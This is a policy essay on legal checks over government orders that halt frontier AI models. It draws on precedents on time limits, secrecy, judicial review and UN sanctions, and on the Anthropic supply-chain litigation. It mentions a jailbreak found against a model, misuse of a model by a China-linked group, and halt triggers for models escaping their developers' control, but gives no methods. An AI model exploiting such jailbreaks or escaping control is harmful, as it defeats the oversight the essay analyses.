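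This is the best evidence that a government can act quickly and still be subject to checks, but it may not apply to halt orders. Ginsburg and Versteeg themselves suggest that the conventional theories came from national security crises and may be right about those. In a pandemic, judges and legislators could read the same death figures as ministers, and doctors could argue about them on television. The evidence against a frontier model is more like intelligence about a terrorist plot, because a few officials and a company hold nearly all of it.

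Active legislatures do not guarantee good decisions either. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* points out that some governments did almost nothing while people died, a failure that limits on emergency power cannot prevent. All fifty American governors used sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, and many state legislatures responded by taking some of those powers away. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. If the same happened after an unpopular halt order, the next official might lack the authority to stop a dangerous model.

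### International bodies after the crisis

Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, applies the idea of emergency powers to international organisations, which also stretch their authority in crises. The political scientist's summary of a related book, E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, compares what happened afterwards. Four of the cases form two pairs:

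| Organisation and crisis | What it did | What happened to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, after September 2001 | Made rules for every state | It kept the power and used it again in 2004 |
| Security Council, after September 2001 | Put terrorism suspects on sanctions lists with no legal remedy | It accepted restrictions after years of pressure |
| World Health Organization (WHO), SARS | Took exceptional measures and claimed new authority | Member states made many of the new powers permanent |
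| WHO, swine flu | Declared a pandemic and took emergency measures | Member states restricted its authority after a backlash, partly over its secret committee |

The United States and most other permanent members wanted the Security Council to keep both powers, so their influence cannot explain why the two cases turned out differently. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to which arguments sounded credible. In 2004 people still feared terrorism intensely, and the new rules burdened only states. The sanctions lists, by contrast, took basic rights from individuals, and the fear had faded by the time the dispute peaked between 2006 and 2012. A European court ruling in 2008 also strengthened the critics.

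If this is right, an international power to halt AI models would probably outlast the crisis that created it. Companies and customers would lose a service, which is a smaller intrusion than freezing someone's bank account without a hearing, and each more capable model would renew the fear that led to the power. But the theory rests on six cases, and it is easier to see which argument was credible after one side has won. A halt that cut off hundreds of millions of users might also provoke a far larger backlash than the one over a few hundred names on a list.

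### When the danger does not pass

Floods recede and most epidemics fade, so emergency powers over them have a natural end. An emergency over an AI model lacks one, because a suspended model remains as capable as it was for as long as someone keeps the weights. The nearest precedent is terrorism. Ackerman objected to calling the response to terrorism a war because wars between states end with a visible surrender or treaty, and no such event would mark the end of a war on terrorism.

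The model may still be dangerous after six months, but by then a legislature has had time to hold hearings, commission tests and pass an ordinary law that keeps it offline. That law would need only a simple majority in Ackerman's chamber, not 348 votes. Officials who ask for another extension should therefore have to show both that the model is still dangerous and that ordinary procedure is still too slow.

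A rule of rising majorities takes less account of new evidence. The fourth vote may require 130 more supporters than the first even though everyone knows only what they knew in March, because quiet months under a halt order provide almost no new information. A better rule would make each extension depend on new tests of the preserved model and of what has changed around it. Software companies may have repaired the flaws it could exploit, or its developer may have built better safeguards, as Anthropic did in June. If rival models can now do the same things, keeping one model offline achieves little.

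A legislature may also deadlock. Ackerman's scheme would then put the model back online, while the National Emergencies Act would leave it off for as long as the president likes. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, one mistaken release might be far worse than another two months of suspension. But if legislators extended every suspension justified by such a risk, officials would claim that every model posed one. One compromise is to restore the model in stages when an order lapses, starting with a small group of vetted users, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5.

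A time limit on an emergency power does not help if officials use the power to delete an AI system's weights, because the weights would still be gone after the power expired. Deletion should therefore require an ordinary law, or at least a separate decision after the emergency.

The other way to get around a time limit is to declare a new emergency. Developers release new models every few months, and an official could let one order lapse and issue another against the next model, much as the administration moved its tariffs from one law to the next. Even if each order were short, the company might spend most of the year under one. To prevent this, time already spent under an order would have to count toward the next order's limit, unless officials could show that the new model poses a different danger.

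## Secret proceedings, secret evidence and secret rules

A legislature cannot refuse to renew a halt order it does not know about, and nobody can enforce a time limit if the emergency body will not say when the order began. But these checks don't require the body to publish everything. It could keep at least seven things secret: its existence, membership, rules, evidence, deliberations, votes, and orders.

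The damage secrecy does depends on what is hidden. If the members are secret, outsiders cannot find out whether one of them owns shares in a rival developer. If the rules are secret, a company cannot tell whether it is complying with them, and nobody else can tell whether the body is following them. If only the evidence is secret, outsiders still know about the order and can ask for someone they trust to examine the grounds for it. Secret deliberations hide the milder measures that members considered and rejected, and secret votes hide who is responsible for the result.

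The Commerce Department's June halt order to Anthropic was a confidential letter, and the public learned of it that night because the company announced it. Users notice when a model stops working, but an unreleased model or a training run has no users. If the department had stopped one of those, the order might have stayed hidden for years.

### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) classifies secrets by how well officials hide them. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even its existence, and shallow if people know that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what. An employee can ask what was said at her boss's closed meeting about her work only if she knows the meeting took place.

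Most government secrets fall somewhere in between, so Pozen measures depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. The sort of people can matter more than the number. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a few Justice Department lawyers hear of it, they may try to stop it, because their job is to enforce the law. Before it went out, the June order was a deeper secret by this measure than an ordinary license decision, because the three departments that normally review license applications had not reviewed it.

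The US framework for testing frontier models is a much shallower secret because the public knows it exists, although the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, therefore knew what to ask for. It filed a freedom-of-information request and then sued (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the group had 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), who received copies, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed.

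Such requests do not work against deep secrets, because the law requires people to describe the records they want, and nobody can describe a record they don't suspect exists. Pozen points out that lawsuits have the same weakness, and that officials may even respond to a strong information law by hiding things more deeply. He would require officials to disclose what kinds of action they have taken, for what reasons and under what legal authority, but let them withhold the details. For halt orders, a public register could list each order's date, legal basis and end date. This would reveal an order against an unreleased model without describing what the model can do.

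### Whether citizens can consent to secrecy

The political theorist Dennis Thompson reached a similar position in his essay "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Citizens are supposed to judge what their government does, but some policies stop working once citizens can see them well enough to judge. Thompson argues that the public should decide whether to allow such secrecy. Under a test he had already developed with Amy Gutmann, officials may hide the details of a policy, but they must disclose that the policy exists and that they are withholding details. Citizens decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and they review the details after officials have carried it out.

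A statute would pass this test if it let the Commerce Department withhold the description of a jailbreak for 90 days and then required the department to publish an explanation. The framework does not pass. Citizens know that it is secret, but they can't see the policy itself, and Congress never voted to keep it from them. The first principle for reform in *Secret Law* (2018) is that the extent of secret law should not be secret.

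The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska is more favourable to secrecy. Mokrosinska (2018) argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* that people disagree about which government information they are entitled to, so a democracy has to settle the question by legislation. If an information act gets its authority from that process, so do its exemptions. This is a good defence of secrecy under an exemption passed by a legislature, but it does little to defend secrecy under an exemption the executive created for itself.

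Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), doubts that the Gutmann and Thompson test would restrain anyone. The executive has to estimate the harm that a disclosure would do, which Sagar compares to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even giving reasons for secrecy can reveal something, so the executive also decides how much to explain. His example is the total US intelligence budget, which governments had refused for decades to publish because it might expose sources and methods. That example now counts against his argument, because Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring publication of the total, and the government has published it every year without apparent harm.

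Sagar's objection to secret overseers is stronger. In an ordinary committee, one honest member can go public if the majority is covering something up. A committee that handles secrets cannot allow this, so it has to vote on what to disclose. Members from the president's party may then protect the president, while a majority from the other party may release whatever embarrasses him. Citizens cannot tell whether either is happening without seeing the same secrets. Sagar concludes that appointing overseers shifts the risk of abuse to them rather than removing it.

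Sagar argues that democracies depend on leaks in practice. *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz's review of Sagar's 2013 book in a CIA journal, explains why Sagar found little comfort in this. Leakers often prompt courts and legislators to act, but nobody elected or appointed them, they follow their own sense of right and wrong, and they are poorly placed to judge how much damage a disclosure will do.

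Sagar was writing about intelligence agencies, which control nearly all the information about their own work. A government that halts a commercial AI model lacks that control because the company can run its own tests, as Anthropic did with Fable, although the government could forbid the company to speak. The technical details may also need to stay secret for less time. Once developers have blocked a jailbreak, a description of it is much less useful to attackers, so a full review a few months later is more realistic than it would be in a case involving a spy's identity.

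### The case for secrecy over a model

Defenders of secrecy can offer at least five reasons for it. None covers all seven items.

| If officials publish, they may | Items this can justify hiding | Items it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a dangerous capability | Technical evidence, test questions, and the parts of the deliberations that describe them | The body's existence, members, general rules, votes and orders |
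| Expose an intelligence source | Evidence and the discussion of it; in rare cases, an order | The body's existence, members, general rules and votes |
| Warn an adversary | A planned order, with the evidence, discussion and votes behind it, until it takes effect | The body's existence, members and rules; the order once it is in force |
| Move markets | Deliberations, votes and orders until the announcement | The body's existence, members and rules; the order afterwards |
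| Discourage candid advice | Deliberations, and perhaps how each member voted | The body's existence, members, rules, evidence and orders |

The best reason for secrecy is that disclosure could teach people a dangerous capability, but this applies to less than officials may think. Anthropic told the public in a sentence roughly how Amazon's jailbreak worked, without publishing the prompts, and officials could have described the danger in the same way. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives another reason: early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could help the US government attack and defend computer systems, and the government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. The article also notes that there are no secret tests for new medicines or car safety. That comparison is imperfect because publishing a crash test does not help anyone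 cause a crash.

Source protection as a reason for secrecy deserves more scepticism than it usually gets. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) points out that adversaries already know about many intelligence methods, and that a source is worth protecting only as far as its information matters to the decision. Officials had no spy to protect if they learned from Anthropic's own records that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

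Sometimes, though, even giving the reason for a refusal would reveal the secret. American agencies may then neither confirm nor deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in raising a Soviet submarine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a response is compatible with public accountability if the public has debated the permitted grounds beforehand and someone can check how officials use them. A Glomar response about an order halting a model in public use would be hard to justify, since everyone could see that the model was offline.

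Fear of warning an adversary or upsetting markets justifies delaying disclosure. The US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate decisions can move markets worldwide, announces each decision and how each member voted on the same day. It publishes minutes three weeks later and transcripts after about five years. An AI council could adopt a similar timetable. Without one, people who know about a coming halt order could trade on it.

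The argument that secrecy protects candid advice has the limits that are easiest to stretch. The Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), also by Mokrosinska, describes how the British government refused to release minutes of Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq. The Attorney General argued that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private. The government used a veto meant for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner objected that the most important meetings would always count as exceptional. Any meeting about halting a frontier model would count as exceptional too.

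Publicity also has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials may stop writing things down if they expect people to request their papers. A telephone call, like the one to Anthropic in June, gives a forum less to examine than a letter would. *Secret Government* argues that representatives deliberate best behind closed doors, but only with specific forms of outside accountability and a particular way of selecting participants. This supports closed meetings with full minutes that someone reads later.

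Mokrosinska also doubts that necessity can justify secrecy in a principled way. If officials may override the public's right to know once a threat is serious enough, they lower the threshold as new kinds of threat arise, until it no longer restrains anyone. Frontier AI would give them constant reason to lower it, because each new model can do things the last one could not. A statute can slow this down by listing what officials must publish however serious the threat is.

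### The World Health Organization's unnamed advisers

On 25 April 2009, as a new H1N1 influenza virus spread from Mexico, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan consulted an Emergency Committee of outside experts and declared an international health emergency. On 11 June, after the committee met again, she declared a pandemic. WHO withheld the names of the 16 experts, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside influence.

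The pandemic was milder than many had feared, so people looked again at the declaration, which had activated government contracts to buy vaccine. In June 2010 the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that drug companies had paid experts who helped write earlier WHO influenza guidance. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO's lack of transparency the same month. Outsiders could not check whether the committee's members had similar ties until WHO published their names on 10 August 2010, when Chan declared the pandemic over. Several members had declared links to vaccine or drug makers.

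In May 2011, a review panel led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It still criticised WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret. Anonymity might have suited a committee that met for a day, but this one sat for more than a year, and the secrecy had encouraged suspicion that WHO had something to hide.

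WHO has named the members of later committees, including those on Ebola and COVID-19. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. WHO also published the split and the arguments on both sides, without saying who made them. This let people see that he had overruled most of his advisers, and why, while leaving the experts some freedom to speak. Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 require WHO to tell states who is on the committee and what its views are.

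### A court that usually hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may spy on people suspected of working for foreign powers. Its existence and its judges' names are public, but it hears most applications in secret, with only the government present. From 1979 to 2012 it approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11.

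Critics call this a rubber stamp. The judges reply that the count leaves out applications that government lawyers changed or withdrew after the court's staff raised objections. When the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, had the court count these changes in the summer of 2013, it found substantial ones in 24 percent of cases. Later, more detailed statistics show that in 2018 the court received 1,318 applications, granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, denied 42 in part and denied 30 completely. It denied just over 2 percent outright, but changed or refused about a quarter in all. This suggests the judges do some real checking, though outsiders still can't tell whether they refused the right applications.

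The court also made secret law. In 2006 it accepted that a statute on business records allowed the government to collect the telephone records of nearly everyone in the United States. Some members of Congress knew, but the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked an order in June 2013. Two years later an ordinary appeals court, after hearing both sides, held that the statute did not allow the programme.

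Congress responded in June 2015 by telling the court to appoint at least five outside advisers with security clearances, and to consult one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds this inappropriate. It also required the government to review important opinions for release. These changes dealt mainly with secret rules, and there was still no one to argue against routine applications. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, without consulting an outside adviser. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. A judge reviewing a halt order in secret would face the same risk of missing errors in test results that only the government had explained, so an adviser for the developer and its users would need to challenge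 the facts as well as the law.

### The Security Council's closed consultations

The Security Council's rules require it to meet in public unless it decides otherwise. But it does much of its negotiating in "informal consultations", which do not count as meetings. Only the 15 members and UN officials attend, and the UN keeps no official record. In the mid-1990s the Council held more than 200 of these sessions a year, and they outnumbered its formal meetings. In 2018 it held about 120, compared with roughly 275 public meetings.

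These are shallow secrets, because the UN announces the consultations in advance and the Council then votes in public. The public doesn't hear what members argued before the vote. On 21 April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, all 15 members voted to cut the UN peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. The journalist Linda Melvern later obtained an account of the consultations, which showed that members had concentrated far more on the peacekeepers and a ceasefire than on the killing of civilians.

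Diplomats defend the consultations because governments find it easier to drop a demand they have not made in public. This is the argument from candid advice, and it does not rule out keeping a record. The Council could keep minutes and release them after several years, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts. For a halt order, it could also invite the country where the developer is based, which at present would be excluded from the consultations unless it were a Council member.

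### Advisers outside the information law

The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, but not the president's closest advisers. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the National Security Council is not an agency, because it works closely with the president and has no substantial authority of its own. A federal appeals court in New York agreed in *Main Street Legal Services v. National Security Council* (2016), after a law firm asked for the council's 2011 minutes and records about drone killings.

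So a requester can ask the Commerce Department for its papers on the June order, although the department may withhold many of them. But the requester can't use the Act to get the National Security Council's papers from the council itself. Presidential records become open to requests five years after a president leaves office, and some can stay closed for twelve. This gives a president a reason to make controversial decisions with White House advisers and have an agency only sign the order. The Super Intelligence Force may also be outside the Act if it only advises the president.

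### What a review framework could publish

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review frontier models before release and may classify the tests. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out five things. The table lists her questions and, for each, what officials could publish and what they could reasonably withhold.

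| Question | Could be public | Could stay classified |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The capabilities that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides | The tests and their pass marks |
| How long can a review last? | The maximum, when the clock starts, the grounds for extending it and the possible outcomes | The technical findings behind an extension |
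| Who gets early access? | Who decides, and the criteria for choosing organisations | Weaknesses in a particular organisation's systems |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | The appeal procedure and the way out of a restriction | Narrow passages of the written reasons |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews, their length and results, and prompt notice of any restriction | Specific technical findings |

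Export controls on encryption are a precedent, because for decades the government published the key lengths that made a product subject to control while keeping its methods for assessing products secret. No number works as well for AI. Some laws and bills set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which is 10<sup>26</sup> operations in several American proposals and 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU's AI Act. Developers know this figure in advance, but more efficient training can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and later training can add abilities without crossing it. De Mooy would therefore use a published threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

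Publishing the triggers could help companies design around them, but keeping them secret means that only some companies learn the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria.

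De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five ways, with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. The conditions matter because the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. If time runs out, De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. This would prevent officials from delaying a release indefinitely by not deciding, but a developer could also release a dangerous model because a tester was slow. Officials would therefore need a power they could use quickly.

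Her proposal also covers officials who fail to report. Shortly after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and faced no penalty. Under De Mooy's proposal, any failure to report would go to an inspector general or Congress, and the whole review power would lapse if the failures continued. Officials who wanted to keep the power would then have a reason to publish.

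## Review by courts and independent reviewers

Published reasons for a halt order are most useful when someone independent, usually a judge, can examine them and overturn the order. In judicial review, a court examines only whether an official decision was lawful. A judge who thinks a halt order unwise should still uphold it if the official had the power to make it and used that power properly.

### What a reviewing court asks

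Judges generally check that a law authorised the order, that the official took the required steps (such as giving the company notice and hearing its reply), that evidence supports the stated danger, and that no milder measure would have been enough. The last check is a test of proportionality, which European courts apply as a general principle and American courts apply mostly when a statute or a constitutional right calls for it.

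A company can win its case and still not get its model back. If the order's only fault was the lack of a hearing, the official can hold one and issue the same order again.

In national security cases, judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about the evidence or about whether a measure is proportionate. Officials have intelligence and specialists that a court lacks, and some of what they know cannot be disclosed in open court. A judge who wrongly lifts an order might also contribute to a disaster, and voters cannot remove a federal judge for it. These are reasons to trust officials' predictions about danger, but not their reading of statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The argument that officials have more expertise is also weaker for AI than for espionage, because the developer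 usually knows more about its model than the government does.

### Kadi's eleven years on a list

On 17 October 2001, a Security Council committee added the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden. Every state then had to freeze his assets. The committee consists of diplomats from the 15 Council members, who meet in private and decide by consensus. The committee gave Kadi no warning, evidence or hearing. Two days later the European Commission added his name to an EU regulation, which froze his assets throughout the EU.

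Kadi could not sue the Council, so he challenged the EU regulation. The lower EU court ruled against him in 2005. It reasoned that reviewing the regulation would in effect mean reviewing the Council's decision, which takes priority over other treaties under the UN Charter. It was willing to check only for breaches of the most basic norms of international law.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed this on 3 September 2008. It held that every EU regulation must respect fundamental rights, even one that only carries out a Security Council decision. The judges were therefore reviewing the EU regulation, not the Council's resolution. They accepted that the authorities could not warn Kadi in advance, since he might have moved his money. But they held that the authorities should have told him the grounds afterwards and given him a chance to answer. The Court annulled the regulation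 as it applied to him, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistake.

The Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Court of Justice confirmed the result on 18 July 2013. It required the EU authorities to show that at least one of their reasons was specific and had a sufficiently solid factual basis. They could show secret evidence to the judges alone, who would decide whether the secrecy was justified. If the authorities did not produce the evidence, the judges would decide on the material they had. Kadi had answered the allegations in detail, and the EU institutions had little beyond the summary and no evidence to rebut him.

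The UN committee had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012. Seven months before that, a federal judge in Washington had applied a deferential standard and upheld a separate American freeze on his assets. Kadi's chances therefore depended heavily on how closely a court was willing to review the sanctions against him.

### The Ombudsperson and the Al-Dulimi ruling

The first Kadi judgment created a problem for the Council, because European governments could not indefinitely obey both the Council and their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010.

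A person who wants to come off the list writes to the Ombudsperson, who spends four months collecting information from governments. The Ombudsperson then has two months to put the case to the petitioner, usually in person, and hear the answers. Either period can run two months longer. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee on whether there is enough information today to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing.

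At first the committee could remove someone only by consensus, so any one member could keep a name on the list. The Council reversed this in 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. A permanent member could use its veto there, but no member referred a case to the Council in the office's first decade.

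By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed roughly 90 cases, and more than two-thirds had ended in removal from the list. That share doesn't measure how often the committee was wrong, because people with good arguments are more likely to apply, and someone who belonged on the list in 2001 may since have broken with al-Qaida. Still, many people were on the list without a current justification, and the committee had not found them itself.

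The Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on the Council's other lists can write to an official called a focal point, who makes no recommendation that takes effect by default. The Ombudsperson also cannot force a government to hand over intelligence. The Ombudsperson has worked on a consultant's contract, which gives little protection to someone whose job can involve contradicting powerful states.

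The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, considered one of those other lists in *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016). The Council had identified Khalaf Al-Dulimi as the head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. Switzerland froze his assets and those of a company he managed, and prepared to confiscate them. The Swiss courts refused to examine whether he belonged on the list. By 15 votes to 2, the European judges held that this refusal violated his right to a court. They presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so explicitly, and the resolution did not explicitly bar judicial review. The Swiss courts should therefore at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary.

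After these cases, people on the main terrorism list got reasons for their listing, someone to hear their reply and a realistic way to get off the list. But the Council can still list people before hearing from them, and no court can annul its decision. The Council could also try to get around *Al-Dulimi* by expressly forbidding national courts to review a measure.

A developer under a Council halt order could use these precedents in Europe, but winning there would not get servers in Virginia restarted. The UN's own procedure, with six months of inquiry and dialogue followed by a 60-day wait, is tolerable for some sanctions but would be too slow for AI, because several new generations of models can appear in that time. An equivalent reviewer for AI would have to decide within days and be able to test the preserved model.

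### Two courts and one blacklisted company

The litigation over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the closest American example. The designation excluded Anthropic from defence work but did not stop any model, and a government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to take a product off the market. The judges still had to decide how far to trust officials who invoked national security against an AI company.

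The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

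The formal notices that followed relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review measures under the 2018 act. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

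In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the challenge. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court's reasoning that the company faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The court did speed up the case and heard arguments in May.

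Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A divided appeals panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
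|---|---|---|
| Power | Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract | The 2018 act covers anyone who can manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Procedure | Officials should have given notice first, because nothing was urgent | Urgency excused the lack of notice, and Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Evidence | A four-page memo did not support the alleged danger | Officials had "ample support" for doubting that Claude would work as needed |
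| Milder measures | Officials showed no sign of having considered any | Hegseth could reasonably conclude that none was available |
| Free speech | The government was punishing criticism | The government was responding to a refused contract term |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, also wrote the memo on the risk, a task the department's own rules gave to its intelligence under secretary. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. His main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. This was unfounded, because the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government later stopped relying on the claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could readily have cleared this up if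 anyone had asked. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

In Washington, the outcome depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read it as arrange, operate or control. The court could therefore accept that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports, and still find that it was manipulating Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and so must mean something deceptive and hostile. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security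 threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Henderson has the stronger argument, because almost every supplier controls how its own product works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk. The majority would presumably answer that Congress chose broad words and can narrow them.

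The majority's treatment of procedure matters more for halt orders. The 2018 act lets officials postpone notice for an urgent security reason, and the majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. It also considered any procedural failings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reasoning, denying someone a hearing matters less when the official is less willing to change his mind. Lin applied a stricter test, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the decision.

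The D.C. Circuit attributed its conflict with Lin's ruling to the different wording of the two statutes. That can explain the disagreement over the government's statutory power, but not over free speech or the right to a hearing, which come from the same Constitution in both cases. The result also shows how the government benefits from having several legal bases for its actions. Lin's injunction is permanent, but the restrictions under the 2018 act still apply to contractors, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

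On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

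The same court does not accept every claim of emergency. On 4 December it stood by its decision to strike down an Energy Department emergency order that would have kept a Michigan coal plant open (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). An order to halt an AI model could resemble either case, depending on whether officials describe the danger as military.

### Approval before a halt, or review after it

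Anthropic wants a judge to decide before the government can halt a model. Its draft federal bill, described in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, would let only the Commerce Department apply for a halt, and only to the federal trial court in Washington. A California state report from November 2026 instead recommends that officials halt the model at once, after which the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

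| | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | A federal judge | State officials, with immediate effect |
| Danger required | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Causes covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control | Any cause that meets the standard above |
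| Who assesses the model | Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department | Licensed verification organisations that give the state unredacted findings |

Under a California proposal, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger was over. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a fallback for when companies refuse to contain their own systems. The legislature would have to pass the proposal before it became law.

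Anthropic opposed part of this approach in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 October. According to CNA, it argued against requiring switches that shut down whole models and preferred targeted steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. Targeted steps make sense when officials can identify the agent or customer, but they would not help against a weakness that any user can exploit.

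The thresholds in Anthropic's bill closely match a definition in a 2025 California law, which requires large developers to assess risks of 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion in damage (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). They are sensible for deciding which risks a company must plan for, but very high as a condition for halting a model, especially since the risk must also be imminent. If a model were helping criminals lock hospital computers and 20 people were likely to die, a judge might have no power to halt the model.

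Both plans also depend on evaluators who may want to please the companies. Under Anthropic's bill, AI developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, CalMatters reported. California's report suggests the state could assign auditors itself.

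Requiring a judge's prior approval would probably have prevented the June halt. The Commerce Department would have had to show the judge the Amazon findings, and Anthropic could have answered that other public models found the same flaws. But the same requirement can also delay a necessary order.

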